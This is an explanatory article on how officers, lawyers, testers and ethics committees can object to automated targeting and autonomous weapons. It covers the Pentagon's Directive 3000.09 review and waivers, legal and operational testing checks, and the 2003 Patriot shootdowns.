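# Internal dissent over automated decisions in militaries and intelligence agencies

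## What is being automated and who inside can object

Internal dissent over automated decisions arises when officers, analysts, lawyers, engineers or testers object to their own institution's use of machines in deciding whom or what to attack. The machine may be a program that ranks buildings for bombing, a drone that picks its own target, or a warning system tied to nuclear missiles. Such disputes date from the Cold War. They became widely known in 2018, when Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and the 2026 war on Iran has made them more consequential. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared under oath that US forces had used AI in that war to strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours (Task & Purpose, *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*), or about one every three minutes.

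Insiders are well placed to question automated decisions because they see the data, the error rates and the deadlines. But the institution can also give them orders, transfer them and prosecute them. Their influence depends on which decision is automated, at which step, and which channels they have for objecting.

### Suggesting, selecting and launching

A decision-support system suggests targets, priorities or actions for a person to approve. The Maven Smart System, the US military's AI-enabled targeting and command software, is one example. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a person. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* treats the Israeli Harpy drone as arguably an early example, because it could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s. Ukrainian intelligence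 describes the Russian V2U drone as an autonomous weapon, but *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says Russia is close to full autonomy in a drone and has not yet achieved it.

Automating a nuclear launch changes who concludes that an attack is under way or who orders the response, while the missile itself can stay the same. Under launch on warning, the practice of firing when sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed, people have only minutes to doubt the sensors.

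People conflate these systems partly because human control comes in degrees. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each use of force before it happens. With a human "on the loop", a person watches and can intervene, but the weapon proceeds if nobody does. The Pentagon also recognises semi-autonomous weapons, which may engage only the targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether a person selected those targets.

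A change in policy can let a weapon attack without a human decision, even if its hardware stays the same. Anduril, a US arms maker, sells Altius drones that can carry out a whole mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether each one attacks. A new instruction could remove the operator from that decision.

The official standards leave much undefined, and the American one does so deliberately. The US requires "appropriate levels of human judgment"; The Cove, an Australian Army website, compares this with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "clear human responsibility". American diplomats argued in 2016 that the right level depends on a weapon's surroundings. This is reasonable, since a ship's missile defence and a drone over a city need different supervision, but it leaves an objector with no fixed requirement to cite. Directive 3000.09,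 the Pentagon's rule on autonomy in weapons since 2012, also bans nothing outright. Michael Horowitz, the official who presented its revision in January 2023, told reporters that it did not prohibit developing any particular weapon system, according to Breaking Defense.

The directive's requirements apply to weapons, so they do not cover decision-support software that only recommends targets, even if people rarely reject its recommendations. CSIS wants the Pentagon to count software that selects targets as a weapon in its own right, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That same month, a House draft of the defence bill called for guidelines on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions to use force, according to *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* in Air & Space Forces Magazine.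 CNN quoted Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as responding to such concerns that "humans make decisions", but even if they do, that does not establish how much they looked at before deciding.

### The steps from intelligence to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes American targeting as a six-phase cycle. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's account of internal documents, reports that the Pentagon approved a new version of the doctrine in April 2026, with a larger role for AI in designating targets. The 2018 edition is still useful for showing who does what.

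The commander first sets objectives and guidance on what matters most, how a target must be identified, and who may approve targets on the commander's behalf. Analysts then develop targets. For a suspected arms depot, for example, they open an electronic folder and record how the enemy uses the building and where a weapon should hit it. Intelligence agencies may then check whether the building really is an arms depot, a step called target vetting. In validation, a board or similar body may also confirm that striking it would fit the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Schools, hospitals and other protected sites go on a separate no-strike list.

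Next, planners match weapons to the target and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander approves, amends or rejects the resulting list, with advice from lawyers. Units plan and carry out the attack, and the cycle ends with an assessment of the damage. The attack has its own short sequence, which the military calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. When a target turns up unexpectedly, the checks have to fit inside that sequence, and a single aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons can complete nearly all of it with a much shorter approval process. Targeting already involved haste and thin staffing before AI.

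Machines can do almost all of these steps without a person. Software can spot the depot in satellite images, fill in the folder, rank the target, choose the bomb and calculate the likely deaths, and an autonomous weapon system can do the rest. But the 2018 doctrine explicitly bars any "mechanistic or numeric process" from settling by itself whether to strike when civilians could die, and the most sensitive cases go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

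A commander can still approve targets after analysts have been removed from the work of developing them. Removing an analyst removes both a check and someone who might have objected, such as the person who would have noticed that a targeted depot closed last year. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control. But software might also catch errors that a tired analyst would miss, including the closed depot. Joseph Votel, a retired general who ran US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts to process it.

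### Orders, refusals and secrets

American military orders run from the President through the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders to the unit. Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 21* stresses that officers swear their oath to the Constitution, not to a head of state, so they must follow orders but refuse illegal ones. In practice, the law favors obedience. 6abc's *Can military members refuse orders?* explains that service members are to presume an order lawful if it concerns military duty and comes from the proper authority, and that a military lawyer has probably judged its legality before it reaches them.

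A service member who misjudges whether an order is lawful risks a court-martial for disobeying a lawful one and may have no defence for obeying an unlawful one. Under Rule 916(d) of the Manual for Courts-Martial, following orders is no defence if the accused knew the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. War on the Rocks describes how this standard applied to Lieutenant William Calley, whom a court-martial convicted over the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam. The court held that even the most ignorant soldier in the army would have known that killing defenceless civilians was illegal.

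Lawyers differ on how strong a duty to refuse follows from this. According to a 2024 article in Lawfare, a national security law website, the rule is in practice a duty to obey only lawful orders. Another Lawfare article objects that military law doesn't define an unlawful order exactly or set a criminal penalty for failing to disobey one. The two readings are closer than they seem, because a soldier who carries out a plainly criminal order to kill is liable for the killing, even though failing to refuse is not a separate offence.

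Very few disputes over automation resemble My Lai, though. An order to use a target-ranking program, or to spend less time checking its output, breaks no obvious law even if it makes unlawful strikes more likely. People who object to such an order are arguing about error rates, and the duty to refuse unlawful orders gives them little protection. Ghiotto (2025) argues that service members lack the tools to judge whether an order is lawful even in a far more extreme case, where a president orders the killing of a political rival. *Refusing Unlawful Orders*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, notes that anyone who refuses faces prosecution led by the chain of command that gave the order.

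Secrecy rules out many of the remaining ways to object. Someone with a classified concern can usually take it to a superior, a military lawyer, an inspector general (an official who investigates complaints inside a department with some independence from its chain of command) or, by prescribed routes, Congress, but not to a journalist or a university statistician who could judge whether the error rate is as bad as it looks. Even colleagues with the right clearance must also have a need to know, so an analyst may never learn that others in the same office share the worry. Objecting is harder still when nobody can readily explain how the software works. Ashley Deeks, a law professor, calls the combination of government secrecy and opaque AI a "double black box" in a 2025 book cited in *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026).

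### How to judge a channel

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the classic account of what people do when an organisation they belong to goes wrong, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished leaving (exit) from speaking up (voice). Loyalty holds people back from leaving and so can give voice time to work. A credible threat to leave gives a complaint more weight, but if leaving is easy, the people who care most go first and the complaints stop. Hirschman argued that staying can also weaken dissent. When officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in Lyndon Johnson's administration, their colleagues came to treat their dissent as a familiar role whose arguments they could discount in advance.

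The distinction between exit and voice fits armed forces awkwardly. An engineer at a contractor can resign at any time, while an officer may owe years of service, and both remain bound to secrecy after they leave. Leaking is a form of voice that takes an objection outside the organization while the leaker stays inside. Refusing a single task is a partial exit, because the person withdraws from that work but keeps the job.

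Whether voice gets anywhere depends on the channel, meaning any route by which a member can put an objection to those who decide. Four questions bring out most of the differences:

- Can the doubter reach the person who decides, or does the objection stop with a middle manager?
- Does it arrive while the decision is still open?
- Can it stop or delay the decision, or only advise against it?
- Can the person objected to abolish the channel, or simply not use it?

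Target vetting, for example, does well on the first two questions and badly on the other two. Under the 2018 doctrine, the intelligence agencies' doubts reach the commander before the strike, and if a lot of time has passed since validation, the agencies should get a second chance to raise them. But their responses "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target", and vetting is optional, so a commander who expects an unwelcome answer can skip it. The Joint Chiefs made vetting optional because vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies and draw analysts away from the risky cases.

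What comes of an objection can be placed on a rough scale.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Stopped | The institution drops the system, the rule or the strike |
| Changed | It goes ahead with a different design, limit or target |
| Delayed | It goes ahead unchanged, but later |
| Recorded | The objection enters a file and the decision proceeds on schedule |
| Punished | The objector loses a post, a clearance, a promotion or their liberty |

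An institution can punish a critic however else it responds to the objection, and it may end the critic's career even if it adopts the advice. A recorded objection may also matter years later, when an investigator reads it.

It is harder to show that the objection caused the outcome. Militaries often drop or delay programmes because they cost too much or do not work, and anyone who was objecting at the time will get the credit. An operator still approves each attack by Anduril's drones, but Just Security observes that such restraint often reflects remaining technical weaknesses, such as the risk of hacking and unintended engagements, so it does not prove that a dissenter won. A decision memo that cites the objection is better evidence, as is a change that matches what the objector asked for and that a budget cutter would have had no reason to make. The strongest evidence is an institution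 still holding back after the money has arrived and the technology has matured, because cost and immaturity can no longer explain its restraint.

### Which cases come to light

The cases outsiders can study over-represent objections that failed, because people leak when the internal routes have failed them. An analyst who talks a commander out of a strike has no grievance to take to a newspaper, and the cancelled strike leaves no damage for anyone to investigate. Successful objections are probably more common than the public record suggests, though nobody can say how much more common.

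Declassification also biases the sample towards old cases. Historians can read Cold War files on nuclear warning, but much of the public information about targeting software comes from unnamed sources and from officials with an interest in defending their programmes. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, describes a Pentagon memo that attributes "dysfunction" to outdated classification and declassification procedures and proposes AI as the remedy.

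After a strike kills the wrong people, investigators look for a memo that warned of it, and in a large bureaucracy they will often find one. Nobody looks for equally worried memos about systems that later worked well. A warning that came true is therefore weaker evidence of the objector's good judgment than it seems, unless one also knows how many similar warnings did not come true, and that number is almost never public.

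## Objecting before a weapon is built: the Pentagon's senior review

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 gives a few senior officials the first formal chance to stop an American autonomous weapon, while it is still a preliminary design. A deputy secretary of defense (the department's second-ranking official) signed the directive in 2012, and a successor reissued it in 2023. Because it relies on approvals rather than prohibitions, an engineer or tester who thinks a weapon is unsafe has to persuade one of those officials or one of their advisers.

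### Who must approve what

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* requires testing and a legal check for every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Autonomous weapons that do not fit an exemption also need senior review. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before it is fielded, or made available for real operations. For that approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

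Before development begins, the reviewers mostly check plans. The design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its users intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The reviewers also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target and guards against malfunction and hacking, that realistic tests are planned, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before the weapon is fielded, they need proof that it has been tested under realistic conditions, that operators are trained and can understand the display and switch functions off, and that programmers can quickly correct unwanted behaviour.

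The directive sets no numerical limits for these requirements. It makes the research chief responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but doesn't specify them. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. A tester who finds that a drone picks the wrong vehicle one time in 25 can therefore report the error rate, but can't cite a limit that it exceeds. The reviewers decide whether that rate is acceptable.

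The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised defences that protect crewed vehicles, ships or bases by shooting at equipment, such as incoming missiles, when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against equipment
- non-lethal weapons, such as some jammers, that disable equipment without physical force

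Cyber weapons, mines and unarmed drones fall outside the directive altogether, as decision-support software does.

### One munition, step by step

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it. Suppose the Army wants one that can search a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for mobile rocket launchers and attack any it recognises, without a person approving each attack.

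The munition has to go to the three reviewers because nothing in the 2023 flowchart exempts it. It is new, so no earlier approval covers it. The Army could add a second mode in which an operator picks each launcher, but the munition would still need review because the flowchart exempts only weapons meant solely for semi-autonomous use. The two exemptions for defensive weapons do not apply because the drone goes out looking for launchers, and the non-lethal exemption does not apply because it explodes.

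The Army could avoid the senior review by describing the same drone differently. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on intended use, so the drone is exempt if the Army states that an operator will always select the launchers and leaves out the autonomous mode. Programmes must document such a decision before development and again before fielding, but the directive doesn't require any outside official to agree with it. A working group of officials from the policy, legal, testing and other offices can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a military service or agency asks. An engineer who thinks the paperwork misdescribes the software has no right under the directive to request the group's advice.

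If the Army is candid about the drone, several people could each stop it alone.

| Stage | Who could stop it alone | How | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Secretary of the Army | Declines to support it | Another service can propose something similar |
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, or vice chairman | Refuses approval | The deputy secretary can waive the review |
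| Operational testing | Director of operational test and evaluation | Rejects the test plan | Covers only major programmes and others under the director's oversight |
| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, or vice chairman | Refuses approval | The deputy secretary can waive the review |
| Use in the field | Regional commander | Declines to use it, or keeps an operator choosing targets | The next commander may decide otherwise |

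The reviewers have much more power than intelligence agencies have in target vetting, where the agencies' doubts do not bind a commander. If one reviewer refuses, the flowchart ends in an instruction not to develop or field the system. But the under secretaries are political appointees, and their superiors can pressure or replace them. The director of operational testing, who probably knows the most about how the weapon fails, is not an approver. The director's office has a seat in the working group, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff in 2025.

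The deputy secretary can also waive the whole review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define that phrase or set a time limit on waivers. Any of the four reviewers can ask for one. If the under secretary for policy refuses to approve the Army's drone, the research chief can ask the deputy secretary for a waiver without persuading the colleague who objected.

### From the 2012 compromise to the 2023 revision

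Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, signed the first version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) on 21 November 2012. It let existing kinds of automatic defence continue, provided they did not select humans as targets, and required two rounds of approval for most other autonomous weapons. Carter could also have banned weapons that choose their own targets or left them to the ordinary buying process. The public text does not show which offices had wanted a different policy.

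It also barred a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle from choosing new targets if it lost contact with its operator. This was a real restriction, because jamming is one of the main reasons for wanting autonomy. The 2023 exemption drops that sentence and instead excludes any weapon with a mode in which it is meant to act autonomously, so a drone designed to find its own targets when jammed would still need review.

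According to Lawfare, many people inside and outside the Pentagon wrongly believed that the directive banned certain weapons. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the drafting of the 2012 version, told Breaking Defense that it required a review without explaining how to get one. Michael Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change" and attributed its timing to a rule that the Pentagon must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

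The revision added the flowchart, the working group and the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, and the document grew from 15 pages to 24. It also made several less prominent changes that mostly favour developers. Testing and training now have to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated, whereas in 2012 they had to "ensure" it. Automatic defences no longer need to be in the same place as the base they protect, so a supervisor may be monitoring them through a network that an enemy can cut. Breaking Defense notes that this could save lives if jamming comes just before a missile attack, but could lead to deaths if the system fires in error, as Patriot air-defence launchers did in 2003.

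The exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles is also new. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" makes the exemption very broad, because almost any weapon can count as self-defence for a drone over enemy territory. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, but Breaking Defense notes that enemy tanks usually have crews inside.

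The waiver clause also changed. The 2012 clause named the three reviewers together as the people who could request a waiver. The 2023 clause lets any one of four officials request one, which makes it easier to bypass a lone objector. Under the 2012 clause, a waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 clause drops that exception, but this matters less than it seems to because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the military services to carry out legal reviews.

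### A brake or a green light

Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association thought the 2023 version of the directive was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", however daunting it might sound, because they now knew which criteria to satisfy. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, complained to Breaking Defense that it was "not a policy of self-restraint". Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having procedures, but called the directive an inadequate response to the dangers.

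The directive gives programme managers who once avoided autonomy out of confusion a route to approval, while still letting an under secretary who distrusts a particular weapon block it. Judging which effect is larger would require knowing how many weapons reached the reviewers and what happened to them.

In 2019, about seven years after the directive was issued, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", so the reviewers had apparently refused none. Breaking Defense inferred that either no proposal had met the criteria for review or those that did had received waivers. If none had met the criteria, some programmes may have stayed semi-autonomous to avoid the review. If many did so, the directive restrained weapons even though reviewers refused none.

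Since 2023 officials have been less forthcoming. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon declined to discuss any particular weapon despite months of questions. One senior official said in August 2023 that the process had started, but that the details were "not unclassified". In June 2026 DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* still described the department as largely unforthcoming. The department does not appear to have publicly named any weapon that the reviewers approved or refused, or that received a waiver.

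The Pentagon has good reasons not to tell an enemy which drone can operate without a radio link. A yearly count of reviews and refusals would reveal much less, and the 2019 answer was in effect such a count. Without a yearly count, outsiders cannot tell whether a reviewer forced a safer design or signed everything.

Congress is entitled to know more than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a law requires the Pentagon to report annually through 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. A newer provision, Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must give the rationale, describe the weapon and state the waiver's expected duration. It must be unclassified but may have a classified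 annex.

This makes a waiver harder to hide, but a notice that arrives 30 days later cannot stop an urgent deployment. The notice also need not mention that an under secretary had objected, so a committee would have to ask to find out.

### The order to rewrite the directive

The 90-day order to update the directive came in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a policy on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies that President Donald Trump signed on 5 June. The memorandum also requires yearly reviews of the directive after that. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and holds commanders accountable for civil liberties. It does not use the phrase "human judgment", the central standard of the existing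 directive.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, wrote to Hegseth a week later, focusing on dangers to American forces (Gallego, 2026). He warned that hastily approved weapons might kill US troops, and that an ally might close its bases or airspace if the weapons killed its civilians. He added that an adversary could trigger such an incident by tricking a poorly tested system. He asked how the new directive would prevent these incidents, including those caused by targeting software rather than the weapon itself. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the Pentagon's main office for autonomous systems, had staff working on civilian harm. He set a deadline of 26 June.

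Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* about a week after the letter. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the department ensures a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", and cited Directive 3000.09 to support the claim that an operator always had been. But the 2023 directive does not require this, and the senior reviewers can approve weapons that work without a human in the loop. The Congressional Research Service also notes that "human judgment over the use of force" does not require manual control of the weapon. An officer who objected to a new drone because it had no human in the loop could therefore cite the official's statement to the press, but could not cite the directive.

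The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one. An unpublished version may exist, and the memorandum also called for its own classified annex. A 2023 law gives the defense secretary 30 days to explain any change in the directive to the congressional defense committees, so members of Congress may learn of a rewrite before the public does.

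Until then, predictions about its contents are guesses. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested that it might relax the rules for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while keeping a human in the loop for lethal ones. That would tighten the rules for lethal weapons, since the current directive does not require a human in the loop. Just Security argued in July for more precise definitions within the existing framework. Horowitz told NOTUS he was not especially worried about the update, because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he saw an opportunity for Congress to write the human role into law.

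According to NOTUS, the Senate's draft of the defence bill for fiscal 2027 would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The Pentagon would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress. A Senate panel had approved AI and autonomous weapons rules by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but Congress can still change or drop provisions before the bill becomes law.

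The draft does not define the directive's vague standard, but the Pentagon could not repeal it. The directive is easier to change, since the deputy secretary's office signed both versions and a president ordered a new one in a single sentence. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review.

### The case for faster approval

Supporters of moving quickly argue that delay also gets people killed. CSIS estimates that drones carry out about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most need a constant link to an operator, so a jammer can make them useless. A single small attack drone may occupy three to six people. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the rescue of its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel; a lost drone would have needed no rescue. CSIS argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" because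 Russia learns from every engagement with its more autonomous systems, and the United States cannot learn at that rate by deliberating.

Supporters also expect autonomy to spare civilians. In a 2018 white paper, the US government argued that automated identification and tracking could help weapons hit military objectives more accurately, with less risk to bystanders. NSPM-11 makes a similar claim for AI in general and adds that America's competitors use it with little regard for human oversight. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy in this field may be out of date within six months.

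Counter-drone weapons are the most pressing case. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force promised that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). In November, Hegseth issued a corrected version of guidance meant to speed up approval of these weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

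These are serious arguments for autonomy, but they show less about senior review. A supervised gun that shoots down incoming drones to protect a base is already exempt. The experiments in military exercises that CSIS recommends are exempt too, because the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Horowitz has also said the directive does not cover early research. If no weapon had needed the review by 2019, the review itself cannot have delayed many, although fear of it may have discouraged proposals.

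The argument is stronger for software that changes constantly. If a new algorithm or target set takes a weapon outside the scope of its approval, the weapon needs two more rounds of review. Three senior officials could manage that for a missile that changes every few years, but they would struggle with a drone whose programmers respond to new jamming every few weeks. Approving a range of changes in advance would save time, but an objector would then have to foresee problems with versions that nobody had written yet.

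Hegseth has meanwhile reorganised the offices that buy and use these weapons. In July he ordered the creation of a manager for uncrewed systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) described it as an answer to a buying system that cannot keep pace with technology. The command is supposed to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the powers of the Army or Navy.

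A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets deadlines for the Autonomous Warfare Command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon is to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December, send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly operating by 1 October. A new command of this kind needs legislation. If Congress does not provide it, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

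The 2023 directive covers the whole department, so it would apply to the new command. But it requires only the military services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies to submit weapons for senior review, because the new command did not yet exist. If the command gets the power to develop weapons as well as use them, the rewritten directive will have to specify who submits them for review. Otherwise, the same commander could be responsible for building a drone quickly, deciding whether it counts as autonomous and sending it into combat.

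## Legal review, testing and ethics advice

The officials who conduct the Pentagon's senior review rely on military lawyers to research the law and on testers to fire the weapon at test targets. These specialists examine a system in much more detail than the officials do. A few countries have also added ethics committees. Objecting is part of the job for lawyers, testers and committee members, so they can do it without being disloyal. But most of them can only advise, and they work for the institution whose plans they judge.

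### What a lawyer can block

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires any member state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The state can choose who makes that judgment and need not publish the result. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The Pentagon has required similar reviews under its own rules since 1974, and lawyers under each service's judge advocate general, its top military lawyer, carry out most of them.

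The lawyer reviewing a weapon asks whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes needless suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last question depends on the surroundings and the software. A munition that can tell rocket launchers from lorries in open desert may confuse them in a town, and a software update can change its error rate. The lawyer therefore needs test results, but has only plans to review before development begins.

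Directive 3000.09 requires legal review of autonomous weapons, so a lawyer can delay one by declining to sign. Few officials would want to buy a weapon their own lawyers had called illegal. But the military lawyer's opinion is not final, because the Pentagon's general counsel, a political appointee who is the department's chief legal officer, can take a different view.

Lawyers who advise on particular strikes have even less power to stop them. *Hirono Leads SASC Colleagues in Demanding Answers on Abrupt Firings*, from Senator Hirono's office, quotes a statute that forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with Army lawyers' independent advice to commanders. Commanders can still reject that advice. Maurer (2025) argues in *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* that institutional obstacles prevent lawyers in tactical units from safeguarding against misuse of the military. After a 2019 strike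 at Baghuz in Syria, an Air Force lawyer who suspected a war crime could report it but could not compel an investigation.

### What a tester can stop

In operational testing, ordinary troops try out a weapon in conditions as close to combat as safety allows. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that the aim is to learn whether the weapon would be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York, a radar-guided anti-aircraft gun, failed tests. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to a letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

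The military services run the trials. For major programmes, the director approves the test plans, monitors the tests and reports to the defense secretary and Congress. By law, a major programme cannot move from limited to full production until they have the director's report, but the report need not be favourable. After a negative report, the secretary can cancel the weapon, send it back for repairs or buy it anyway. Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York in 1985 after further poor results. The Army had already spent about $1.8 billion on it.

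A tester can therefore delay a decision by rejecting a test plan, but can only influence the final choice. Testers have much of that influence because Congress sees the same bad test results as the secretary. In December 2024 the office extended its methods to operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems with the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

### Ethics committees in France and Britain

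An ethics committee can question a weapon that is lawful and works as intended. France's defence ministry has a standing ethics committee, the Comité d'éthique de la défense, which gave its opinion on lethal autonomy in *Avis sur l'intégration de l'autonomie dans les systèmes d'armes létaux* (2021). The committee opposed the use, manufacture and export of fully autonomous lethal weapons, arguing that they would break the chain of command, give no assurance of compliance with the law of war and violate French military ethics.

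The government had already renounced the use of such weapons, so the committee was endorsing existing policy. The committee also defined them narrowly, including only weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond the limits first set for them and can then decide to act without a commander's assessment of the situation. A 2020 report from the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, had concluded that fully autonomous lethal weapons did not exist and would be of no operational interest to armed forces.

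The committee accepted a different class of weapon, which a commander can allow to identify and even attack targets within a limited area and time. The hypothetical American munition that searches a ten-by-ten-kilometre area for rocket launchers could fall into this class. France therefore rejects "autonomous" weapons but could still allow much of what the Pentagon means by the term.

The conditions the committee attached could restrain real weapons more than its ban does. It wanted the chain of command to explicitly approve any new operating limits, however urgent the situation. It also wanted to prevent one weapon from giving another a task beyond its original limits, and it asked for legal reviews suited to autonomy. None of its 25 recommendations was binding. ActuIA, a French AI news site, reported that the ministry would study the opinion before taking a position.

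The committee deliberately left out decision-support software. It partly filled this gap in a later opinion that the minister requested, *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*. It recommends adapted legal reviews for AI in military operations as well as in weapons, and recommends limiting each system to defined uses for which it has passed tests.

Britain's Ministry of Defence consulted an AI ethics advisory panel on the policy it published in 2022. The panel could not approve or veto individual projects. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the government to widen the panel's remit and be more open about its advice.

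### The Patriot shootdowns

In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, killing two British airmen and an American pilot. John Hawley, a psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, had warned the Army about the system's automation 11 years earlier. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the warning and what came of it.

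In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower, in more cluttered airspace, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies by Hawley and others suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army told crews not to use that mode when it fielded Patriot in 1984.

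The 1991 Gulf War changed the US Army's view of running its Patriot air defense system in automatic mode. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses involving friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down, and the Army came out of the war confident in the system.

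In 1992 Hawley applied existing research on automation to air defence in an unpublished paper. In the version that the Army released in 2005, he and two colleagues warned that people are poor at supervising machines. They struggle to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, and they stop checking a system that is usually right. When it goes wrong, they are slow to notice and to take back control. Automation may therefore require more training. Hawley urged the people developing the system and its training to be cautious about automatic mode, but "got nowhere". The Army later cut crews' training and experience.

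On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire at such a missile in self-defence, and they fired.

Commanders then added a human check to prevent accidents. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone made them ready. On 2 April radar interference created a false track, which the computer classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, this order caused the first available launcher to fire. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and found a Navy F-18.

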